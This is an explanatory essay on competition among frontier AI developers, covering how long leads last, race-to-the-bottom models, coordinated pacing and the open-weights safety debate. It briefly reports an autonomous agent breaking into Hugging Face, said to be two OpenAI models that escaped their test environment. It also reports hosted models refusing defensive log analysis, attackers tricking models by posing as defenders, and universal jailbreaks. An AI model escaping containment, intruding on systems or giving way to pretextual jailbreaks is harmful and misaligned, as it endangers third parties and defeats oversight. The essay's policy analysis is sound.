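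The developer can also lose money on a lead that lasts the full four months. Rivals usually catch up gradually, and customers may start to leave before the gap has closed. If the extra earnings fall steadily from $1 billion a month to nothing over the four months, they total only $2 billion. But the developer may keep earning extra money after the lead ends. Thompson observes that programmers tend to stay with the coding tool they started with, so customers won during the lead may stay after it ends.

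Prices near the frontier can fall fast. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that near-frontier performance had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. Anthropic's Fable 5 still had the highest score, but Sol scored only one point lower and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. A customer who didn't need the extra point could therefore save more than 60%. How much a developer earns from a lead depends on how many customers have work that needs the extra point, as well as on how many months the lead lasts.

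### From revenue to the next model

If a lead is profitable, the developer can spend the proceeds on its next model. In the invented example, it recovers its $3 billion with $1 billion to spare, so it could put $4 billion into the next model without raising money from investors. If the lead lasts two months, it has only $2 billion. In this way, small differences in the length of a lead could grow over several generations of models. Anthropic's quarterly revenue of nearly $17 billion gives some idea of how much money a leader can draw on, though most of it goes on running costs.

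Thompson thinks developers can fund training by charging lower prices to more customers. When training used more chips than inference, they had to charge a great deal for each answer to pay for the next training run. But now that agents use so many tokens, he expects the inference market to grow much faster than training costs. More customers also bring more data. A developer that runs the model for them can see where it succeeds and fails and use this to improve the next version, but a developer whose open model runs on other companies' computers doesn't get that data.

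This loop has not kept well-funded competitors out. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* said Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had zero chance of becoming one again, citing researcher departures and poor use of compute. Within weeks, Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra, scoring 23 points above Google's previous large model. Google didn't need revenue from a leading model to pay for this. Its parent, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

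Some customers moved quickly too. 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models, spending on Google's models passed spending on OpenAI's after Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. OpenAI's earlier position in that market did not protect it for long. However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, and price may have drawn them as much as quality did, since Neon was about 17% cheaper per task than its predecessor but only slightly better.

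### AI that speeds up AI research

A stronger version of the argument is that leads will grow. If the best model helps its developer build the next one faster, that developer may extend its lead. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, considers the extreme case in which AI does all AI research. Forethought thinks the first such systems could produce far more advanced ones within months, even without more computing power.

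Forethought examines two obstacles to the acceleration. Compute limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought concludes that both would slow progress but might not prevent the acceleration, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient and could continue to shorten them.

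Faster research could widen a lead in capability without making it last longer. If a follower is four months behind and gets the same acceleration from its own models once they reach the same level, it stays four months behind, but the difference in capability grows. If models gain 12 points a year on some test, a four-month lead equals 4 points, and if they gain 36 points a year, it equals 12. For the lead to grow in months as well, the leader needs something that the follower can't get later, such as more compute or a research tool that the leader doesn't sell.

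Experts disagree about how far this has gone. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, some observers see the growing use of AI inside the leading companies as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Google DeepMind's statements in autumn 2026 supported both sides. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and that Google attributed Argon's better-than-expected score to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, lab chief Koray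 Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he also credited it with improving the lab's position against its competitors.

Both statements may be true. The News International reports that the share of Google's code changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. Faster coding also has a limited effect on a whole project. If coding takes 30% of the time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project finishes only 27% sooner, because experiments and decisions take as long as before.

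The October finding is better evidence for the period it covers, since it rests on a measured rate of progress, while Kavukcuoglu, as an executive, has reasons to present his lab as accelerating. But he spoke later, after Google had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. The pace of releases alone is weak evidence of acceleration, because the last model was only a small improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic are also building systems that improve themselves, according to 商傳媒, and a start-up called Recursive has raised $650 million to do the same. If all the leaders speed up together, none of them gains on the others, though their lead over developers with less compute may grow.

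### Keeping the best model in-house

A developer can try to extend its lead by not selling its best model, or by selling it only to a few customers. It can then use the model for its own research while rivals work with weaker ones, and rivals can't train on outputs they never see. Restricting access also saves scarce compute. But the developer gives up revenue and customer data that are supposed to help it build the next model. Developers may also hold models back for safety reasons, and an outsider can't always tell which motive matters more. For example, Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users.

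How much a delay costs depends on how rivals catch up. In the invented example, the developer might keep its model in-house for two of the four months. If rivals are progressing through their own research, only two months of the lead remain when sales begin, and the developer loses $1 billion overall. If they can catch up only by copying the model's outputs, they can't start until it is on sale, so the developer still gets its four months of sales in the lead, and the revenue arrives two months later.

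The essay *Moonshot's Red Queen* applies similar reasoning to a frontier model that Anthropic released slowly to reduce the risk of cyberattacks. It argues that Anthropic acted on sincere beliefs about safety and gave up real revenue. Before K3, when open models trailed by at least six months, two months of restricted access could give defenders time to repair their systems and still leave the developer most of its lead. According to the essay, the gap is probably no longer wide enough for this. A developer might also hold a model back for research alone, but that would be worthwhile only if the model sped up research enough to make up for the lost sales. The October finding suggests that Google's models had not yet done so.

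### Whether a lead that needs renewing is a moat

One objection is that a lead is not a lasting advantage if a company has to pay for a new one every few months. In July 2026, six developers had models that scored above 50 on Artificial Analysis' index, and the highest score was 60. If several of them can afford to compete for each new lead, competition may eliminate all the profit from having it.

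In an extended version of the invented example, two developers each spend the $3 billion, but only one gets the four-month lead and its $4 billion. With an even chance of winning, each can expect $2 billion, so on average each loses $1 billion a round. Both may continue anyway, because a developer that stopped would fall behind and lose its existing customers. The gains then go to customers, who get better models, and to companies that sell chips.

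People who believe in lasting leads reply that the chances are not even. The last winner has more revenue, more customer data and a better model to help with research, and these advantages may be very hard to copy even if each model is easy to match. In their view, the moat is the ability to keep producing leads. This argument is sound in principle, but in the example a developer has to win more than three rounds in four to make money.

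The record so far falls short of that. With 21 changes at the top of the Arena ranking, the average stay there lasted less than two months, though a developer may keep a lead for longer on the long tasks that earn the most. Google's recovery is stronger evidence against a lasting lead, because it came on tests that include such tasks. It suggests that any company with enough money and compute can re-enter the contest, and that the leaders are better protected from poorer rivals than from each other.

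## The view that rivalry makes developers less careful

When a lead lasts only a few months, every developer has a reason to hurry. Safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse harmful requests and protecting its weights from thieves, can delay a release and uses researchers and compute that could go into the next model. People who hold this view think competition leads each developer to do less of this work than it would without rivals, even if all the developers would prefer to be more careful.

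Many people who hold this view work for the developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks more acute. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance.

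In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported Amodei's call for pacing. They also note that critics warn government limits could mainly protect established firms and their profits, so company leaders have a stake in the debate. But the argument about rivalry is older than Anthropic and OpenAI.

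### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

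A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. If any team causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", Armstrong and colleagues' term for how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so gambling is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. It has no reason to gamble as long as

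s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing only its own choice, the leader's safety is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. To win, the leader therefore has to lower its safety until the second team has nothing to gain by taking more risk. If the lead were half as large, the chance of disaster would be 80%.

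The calculation is different if the teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own. Armstrong and colleagues draw each capability at random between 0 and µ, where a larger µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which are one in n with n teams. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en).

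The table applies their formulas to races with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in all these cases, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When capabilities are public, adding teams raises the risk because the gap between the top two is usually smaller in a larger field. The gap averages a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five.

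Ignorant teams are also always the safest in this model, because a team that knows a rival is close knows that a little less caution could decide the race. AI developers can test each other's models on the day of release, so the last column is probably closest to their situation, although they know less about the models their rivals haven't released.

### What the result depends on

The model's results depend heavily on the size of the prize. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI settles the contest, but so far developers that were second one month have often been first a few months later. Coming second means losing only some sales, so e is low. If e falls to 0.2 in the example above, the leader takes full precautions. The model therefore fits ordinary releases poorly, but it fits better if developers believe that one of them will soon build something decisive, such as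 an AI that does AI research by itself.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that developers in a race without a finishing line still have an incentive to hurry, provided that several are close together and being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They concede that it may not, because a company that enters a market later can use the pioneer's research, knows more about customers and regulation, and can often adapt more easily. If a better model earns little extra, a developer loses little by arriving late, so people who see models as a commodity have less reason to fear a race for first place. They may have more reason to fear that developers will cut costs by spending less on safety.

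Rivalry between countries could bring e closer to 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China to build AI far beyond human ability would take time and resources away from safety research. Officials might then accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

The model also assumes that a disaster hurts the team that causes it as much as anyone else. This makes the model too optimistic, because a company may bear only a small part of the harm it causes. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which can injure pedestrians as well as the people who bought the car. They expect companies to underinvest in preventing harm to outsiders unless the law makes them pay for it.

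The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study of how people play a two-player race, show how much this matters. If both players always develop safely, each earns 59 on average. A player who is always unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 if nothing goes wrong, and the rival earns 5.4. If both are unsafe, each earns 68 if nothing goes wrong. If unsafe players have a 30% chance of losing everything, being unsafe earns an average of 85 against a safe rival and 48 against an unsafe one, which is more than being safe would earn in either case. Yet both players earn more when both are safe than when both are unsafe.

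Mutual safety is stable only when unsafe players face a risk of at least 52%, and mutual recklessness remains stable until that risk exceeds 92%. Developers whose mistakes mostly hurt other people face a risk at the low end of this range.

The model also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down. Some don't, since an AI system that reliably does what people ask is safer and easier to sell. The argument applies to the rest, such as an extra month of testing or a filter that sometimes blocks honest customers.

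### When the follower is the danger

In the 2013 model, a small lead is always more dangerous than a large one. Later work makes this less certain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys now can use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. Either state can cause a disaster that harms both.

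If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is not very capable, the state behind waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But if hostility is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it may cut corners because that is its best chance of winning. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the state can compete with a version it understands. People in the experiment behaved similarly, choosing unsafe development more often when they fell behind.

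The size of the leader's lead is therefore not enough to judge the danger among AI developers. A company three months behind and running out of money may have a strong reason to take risks, while one a year behind may have none. Published weights can help either of them. Stafford and colleagues expect greater openness to make two very hostile rivals more careful once they are level, but warn that it could also turn incapable followers into capable ones and so raise the risk dramatically.

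They also found that safety research can sometimes increase the total risk. If it makes the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer, states that would have held back may deploy it. The risk falls again once the technology is safe enough. Their model concerns states and weapons, and companies rarely have as much at stake, but a developer could make the same choice between a powerful AI model and a weaker one that it understands better.

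### Why one careful developer is not enough

If all the developers would prefer a slower and safer race, they might simply agree to have one. Askell and colleagues list five things that would make such cooperation easier:

- the developers trust each other;
- they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a developer loses little if it cooperates and the others don't;
- a developer gains little by breaking its word while the others keep theirs;
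- they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Short leads make the third condition hard to meet, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its position within weeks. The fifth condition is easier to meet if developers believe AI poses catastrophic risks, as many say they do.

Fudenberg and Koh work out when this fear is enough to keep firms from racing. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If the effective risk of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival never slows down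 gains by pausing for a while. Between these values, both racing and pacing are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In one of their examples, safety advances at half of top speed, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, and one firm is slightly ahead. If it slows down and its rival follows, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets only a temporary safe interval and loses its lead. Its payoff is then 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. That 1.5% difference is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race.

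Better information about rivals' progress did harm in the 2013 model of a single race, because knowing that a rival is close encourages a team to gamble. It helps in a continuing race, because firms that can see each other's progress can notice when one breaks an agreement and respond. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing gets harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer before deploying them. Their result seems more relevant to AI developers, who release models every few months and can react to each other.

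Two other models from 2026 include more developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that when an industry's resources are divided among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race to build human-level AI even though they expect to be worse off once somebody has built it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how large the effect could be with three developers. If they race, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe along the way. Under a common limit on the share of compute they spend on research, this takes 69 months and the risk is about 4%. Requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting speed, lowers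 the risk only to 54%. If one developer restrains itself and the others aren't required to, they slow down only partly.

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the developers would choose the assumed speed, so the model isn't evidence that developers are racing. But the conclusion that a common rule achieves much more than one developer's restraint doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and Fudenberg and Koh's example also supports it.

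Developers may not need a government to reach an agreement. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, proposed that developers form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it. Each developer could then lose money if the others were careless. But the insurer could not police developers that didn't join.

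### The lead as a safety budget

Even without an agreement, a developer that is ahead can use some of its lead as time for safety testing and repairs. If it is four months ahead and delays its next model by six weeks, it uses up about a third of its lead. The same delay would use up about two-thirds of a two-month lead, and a developer that was one month ahead would fall behind.

Amodei reasoned this way when Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, which makes six weeks an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

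A developer that slows down alone can delay only as long as its lead over its nearest rival before that rival catches up. If the leading developers slow down together, they keep their order and can delay as long as their lead over the best outsider. Suppose that three closed developers are spaced one month apart and an outsider trails the first by eight months. The first can delay for only a month by itself, but all three can delay together for almost six months before the outsider catches the last of them.

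The closer the outsider is behind the three developers, the less time they can delay together. If it trails the first developer by three months instead of eight, the third developer is only one month ahead of it, so the three can delay for less than a month. Their rank is the same whether the outsider sells its model or gives it away. But if it publishes the weights, other companies can sell the model immediately, and developers that were a year behind can start their own work from it. An agreement to go slowly might then have to include all of them. The outsider also cannot withdraw the weights if it later decides to join the agreement.

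Openness could in theory have the opposite effect. Gan finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every capability finding immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, releases come with a delay, developers keep some research private, and only some developers publish at all, so the others can still race for a lead.

The budget is also less fixed than the arithmetic suggests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing US developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distill from and weaker methods to steal. If half of a follower's progress depended on the leader, a six-week delay would shorten the lead by only three weeks. The actual proportion is uncertain, and a follower that relied only on its own research would not slow down at all.

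There is a separate disagreement about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks an additional year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the US lead over China is nowhere near long enough. If Lifland is right, no plausible lead would allow enough time for the necessary work, and the United States would probably need an agreement with China. If Amodei is right, a lead of 6 to 12 months could provide a useful part of the time needed, but not all of it.

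A developer with a long lead may also choose to release its model at once and collect the higher profits instead of using the lead to work on safety. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. That is the company's own account, and the theory shows only that a developer with a longer lead gives up less by being cautious.

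### Rivals without safeguards

A careless rival can also affect developers that are not racing to be first. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers usually can't judge how safe a complex AI system is, much as passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software. Buyers will not pay more for safety they can't see, so a developer that leaves out safeguards saves money and may lose few customers.

The effect on profit can be large. In the earlier example of tasks worth $10, the developer of a closed model that succeeded 90% of the time could charge at most $1.50 per task because a cheaper open model was available. Suppose the closed model costs $1 per task to run, and new filters block some harmless requests, lowering its success rate to 88%. The highest price the developer can charge falls to $1.30, and its margin falls from 50 cents to 30, a loss of 40%. Without a rival, it could have charged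 up to $9 before the filters and $8.80 after them, so its margin would have fallen by only 2.5%.

Amodei thinks that competition can also push standards up. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but also describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices lead others to adopt them. He says that many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that when he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in it. This could work even when customers can't judge safety, because researchers can. It probably has less influence on developers that don't compete for the same researchers, which may include many of the Chinese companies that publish weights. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

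A rival without safeguards also reduces how much harm other developers' safeguards prevent. Suppose a criminal planning a cyberattack has a 5% chance of success without AI, 20% with an open model that has no working safeguards, and 30% with a closed model that would help if its safeguards were removed. If no open model exists, blocking the criminal on the closed model lowers the chance of success by 25 percentage points. If the criminal can switch to the open model, the same safeguards lower it by only 10 points. Once the open model is as capable as the closed one, the safeguards don't lower it at all. The closed developer still bears the full cost of its safeguards, including the sales it loses when they block honest customers.

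This argument holds only if a freely available model is nearly as useful for crime as the closed one and has safeguards that are weak or easy to remove, which can be tested. Criminals must also switch to it, but some will lack the skill or hardware, and a hosting company may block others. Until the open model catches up, the closed developer's safeguards still keep the most dangerous help from criminals. The lag between the two models therefore determines how long those safeguards remain useful and how long the developer can reasonably delay.

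The developer may have its own reasons to keep its safeguards. If somebody uses its model in an attack, the developer risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of corporate customers, even if the attacker could have used another model. A rival without safeguards therefore probably reduces the safeguards' benefit to the public more than their benefit to the developer. The argument that rivalry makes developers less careful also applies mainly to deliberate misuse. Careful training and monitoring prevent a developer from losing control of its own model, whatever its rivals publish.

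## The view that open rivals make AI safer

Supporters of open models think that competition improves safety on balance, at least when some competitors publish their weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter that Jensen Huang of Nvidia also posted in July, says openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. But they argue that relying only on closed models is also risky, because those models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

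Some arguments for this view depend on published weights. Others would apply equally if several closed developers competed, so they don't justify the risks of publishing weights.

### Research on the weights

Researchers who use a closed model see little more than its answers. Those who have a model's weights can record the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. They can also train the model further to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed.

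Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that some studies need a model without safety filters, such as a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. Closed developers also regularly retire old models, which prevents other researchers from repeating experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its safety research needs access to model weights. Most leading open models are Chinese, so a ban on Chinese models would affect this work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access would be a "big problem for doing research".

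Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers need a model's training data, as well as its weights, to trace how a bias arose or to check whether the model was trained on the test questions.

The letter's comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. A programmer can usually read and correct a faulty line of code, but nobody can read trillions of weights that way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a host can correct a closed model for all its users at once, while a correction to an open model reaches only those who install it. The safety organisation Concordia AI and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, produced the framework jointly.

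Much of the safety research that requires access to model weights could use a year-old open model, so the case for publishing frontier weights depends on the need to study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Closed developers could let researchers examine their weights, but the developers would choose who those researchers were.

### Defence on private machines

Supporters of open models often cite an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent got into its systems through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with hosted models, but they blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran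 Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company in the process.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) says the models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable, and that the attackers were two OpenAI models that had escaped from their test environment. Closed models therefore caused the incident and hindered the response, while an open Chinese model helped.

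Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers can reduce refusals by registering defenders in advance and giving them a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. They can less easily offer the other benefit, keeping all the data on the defender's own machines.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, doesn't think registration is enough. He wants every defender to have powerful models, including defenders no developer would select. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he says in Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). Developers have a reason to require permission, however. Soni and Singh report for Reuters that attackers have tricked models into helping them by pretending to do defensive work.

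Delangue also argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't, and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

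Delangue is right that a defence costs almost nothing to copy, but organisations still have to install it. Suppose a million organisations need the defence, and 5% of those still unprotected install it each week. After ten weeks, about 400,000 would be protected, which is a large benefit, but about 600,000 would still be exposed to attackers who were ready in the first week.

A head start changes these numbers. If defenders can use a closed model for four months before an equally capable open one appears, about 58% are protected when the open one arrives. AISI calls this gap a preparation time. But it helps only defenders who have access to the closed model and whose work it doesn't refuse, which is Delangue's complaint. The two men disagree mostly about how fast ordinary organisations can act, and one well-staffed technology company's success is weak evidence of that.

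### A model that nobody can withdraw

Users of a closed model can lose access to it overnight. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. In a newspaper article quoted in Simple Model's *Artificial Intelligence*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that buyers had learned that the most capable AI on the market has "a shutdown switch".

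Such a loss is a safety problem for an organisation whose security depends on a model, and unannounced changes can be too. According to Noqta's summary, the security researcher Niels Provos argues that users of open weights can stay on one exact version and keep a full record of its reasoning for audits. A hospital that has spent months testing a version can then keep using it. However, nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are released.

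A second closed supplier may be enough protection against losing access to the first. Fortune (2026) reported that after Anthropic's models went offline, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. But the two suppliers were not independent, because the US government also asked OpenAI to initially restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are unrelated, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. If half of each supplier's outages come from government orders that stop both at once, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or fifty times as often. A supplier in another country would reduce this shared risk, as would a downloaded open model for users with the hardware to run it.

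### What competition offers without open weights

Having several developers also limits the damage from any one model's flaws. Kapoor and colleagues compare relying on a single model to the world's reliance on a few processor designs, which made the Meltdown and Spectre flaws a global security risk. Several closed models would reduce this danger if they had different weaknesses, while one very popular open model could increase it. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in a few open models can spread to the many products built on them.

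Open weights give more people power over what AI is allowed to do. A closed developer alone decides which requests its model refuses, while anyone who holds a model's weights can change those rules. A community can therefore adapt the model to its own language and values, but a criminal can also remove the rules altogether. Open weights leave the concentrated market for AI chips largely unchanged, as Kapoor and colleagues note.

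Competition can improve safety directly when a model's failures hurt the people who buy it. Suppose one company's agent leaks confidential data in one task out of 100, a rival's does so in one out of 1,000, and each leak costs the customer $500. The customer should pay up to $4.50 more per task for the rival's agent, so its developer earns money from being careful. But the same customer would pay nothing extra for a model that refuses to help strangers plan an attack, so competition does much less to prevent that kind of harm.

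Buyers also have to be able to see how models differ in safety. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a public comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, which found large differences, with open-weight models faring worst. If buyers act on such results, they will mostly reward closed developers at first, though open developers would then have a reason to improve.

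Zhipu's approach to safety seems to be improving. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in June, but it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Concern for its reputation with buyers may have contributed, but the political argument over open models may also have played a part.

### Counting only the added harm

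Even if these benefits are real, they have to outweigh the harm that open models make possible. Supporters argue that critics overestimate this harm by counting things that criminals could do anyway. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed measuring marginal risk, which is the harm an open model adds to what closed models and existing tools already allow. Their test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
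2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They then applied the test themselves and rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. Attackers already had tools for this, there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for it, and defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. They found considerable added risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and many of these models ran on a phone.

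The result depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. In the earlier example, a criminal's attack succeeds 5% of the time without AI and 20% with an open model. If a share *j* of criminals can already get better help by getting past a closed model's safeguards, the open model raises the average success rate by

(1 − *j*) × (20 − 5) percentage points.

It adds 15 points if the safeguards always hold, 7.5 if half of the criminals get past them, and nothing if all of them do. So an open model looks less harmful when closed models are badly protected. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are methods for getting past a model's safeguards in general, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a closed developer can repair such weaknesses, which lowers *j*, so an open model that added little harm at release may add more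 later.

Comparing each new open model only with the last one can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each release raises a criminal's chance of success by two percentage points, each looks nearly harmless, but ten releases add 20 points. An analyst can avoid this by also comparing each model with a world without open models, as the second step of the test requires.

### How the answer changes with capability

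Kapoor and colleagues rated cyber risk low on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026 both assumptions had become less certain. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in two closed models in April, and it found open models only four to seven months behind the frontier on its tests. Repeating what a search engine finds adds almost nothing to a criminal's chances, but a model that can carry out most of an attack by itself could add a great deal.

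The answer also depends on the kind of attack. A company can sometimes repair faulty software within days. In Anthropic's reply to the industry letter, Dario Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defense against it would take years even in the best case. If so, giving attackers and defenders the same model would help the attackers more.

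Tse and colleagues, however, note that the largest open models need costly hardware and skilled staff, which limits serious misuse mainly to well-resourced attackers. This barrier will weaken as smaller models become more capable. They also found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes people more likely to lose control of AI, and their framework leaves that risk out for now.

They still advise stricter limits for open models, because a developer can't add monitoring or restrict access after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes that developers open a model in stages, according to how safe they have shown it to be. Both proposals are compatible with the marginal-risk test, because an open model can pass it for one danger and fail it for another, and a weaker model's result doesn't carry over to a stronger one.

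### The dispute over the companies' motives

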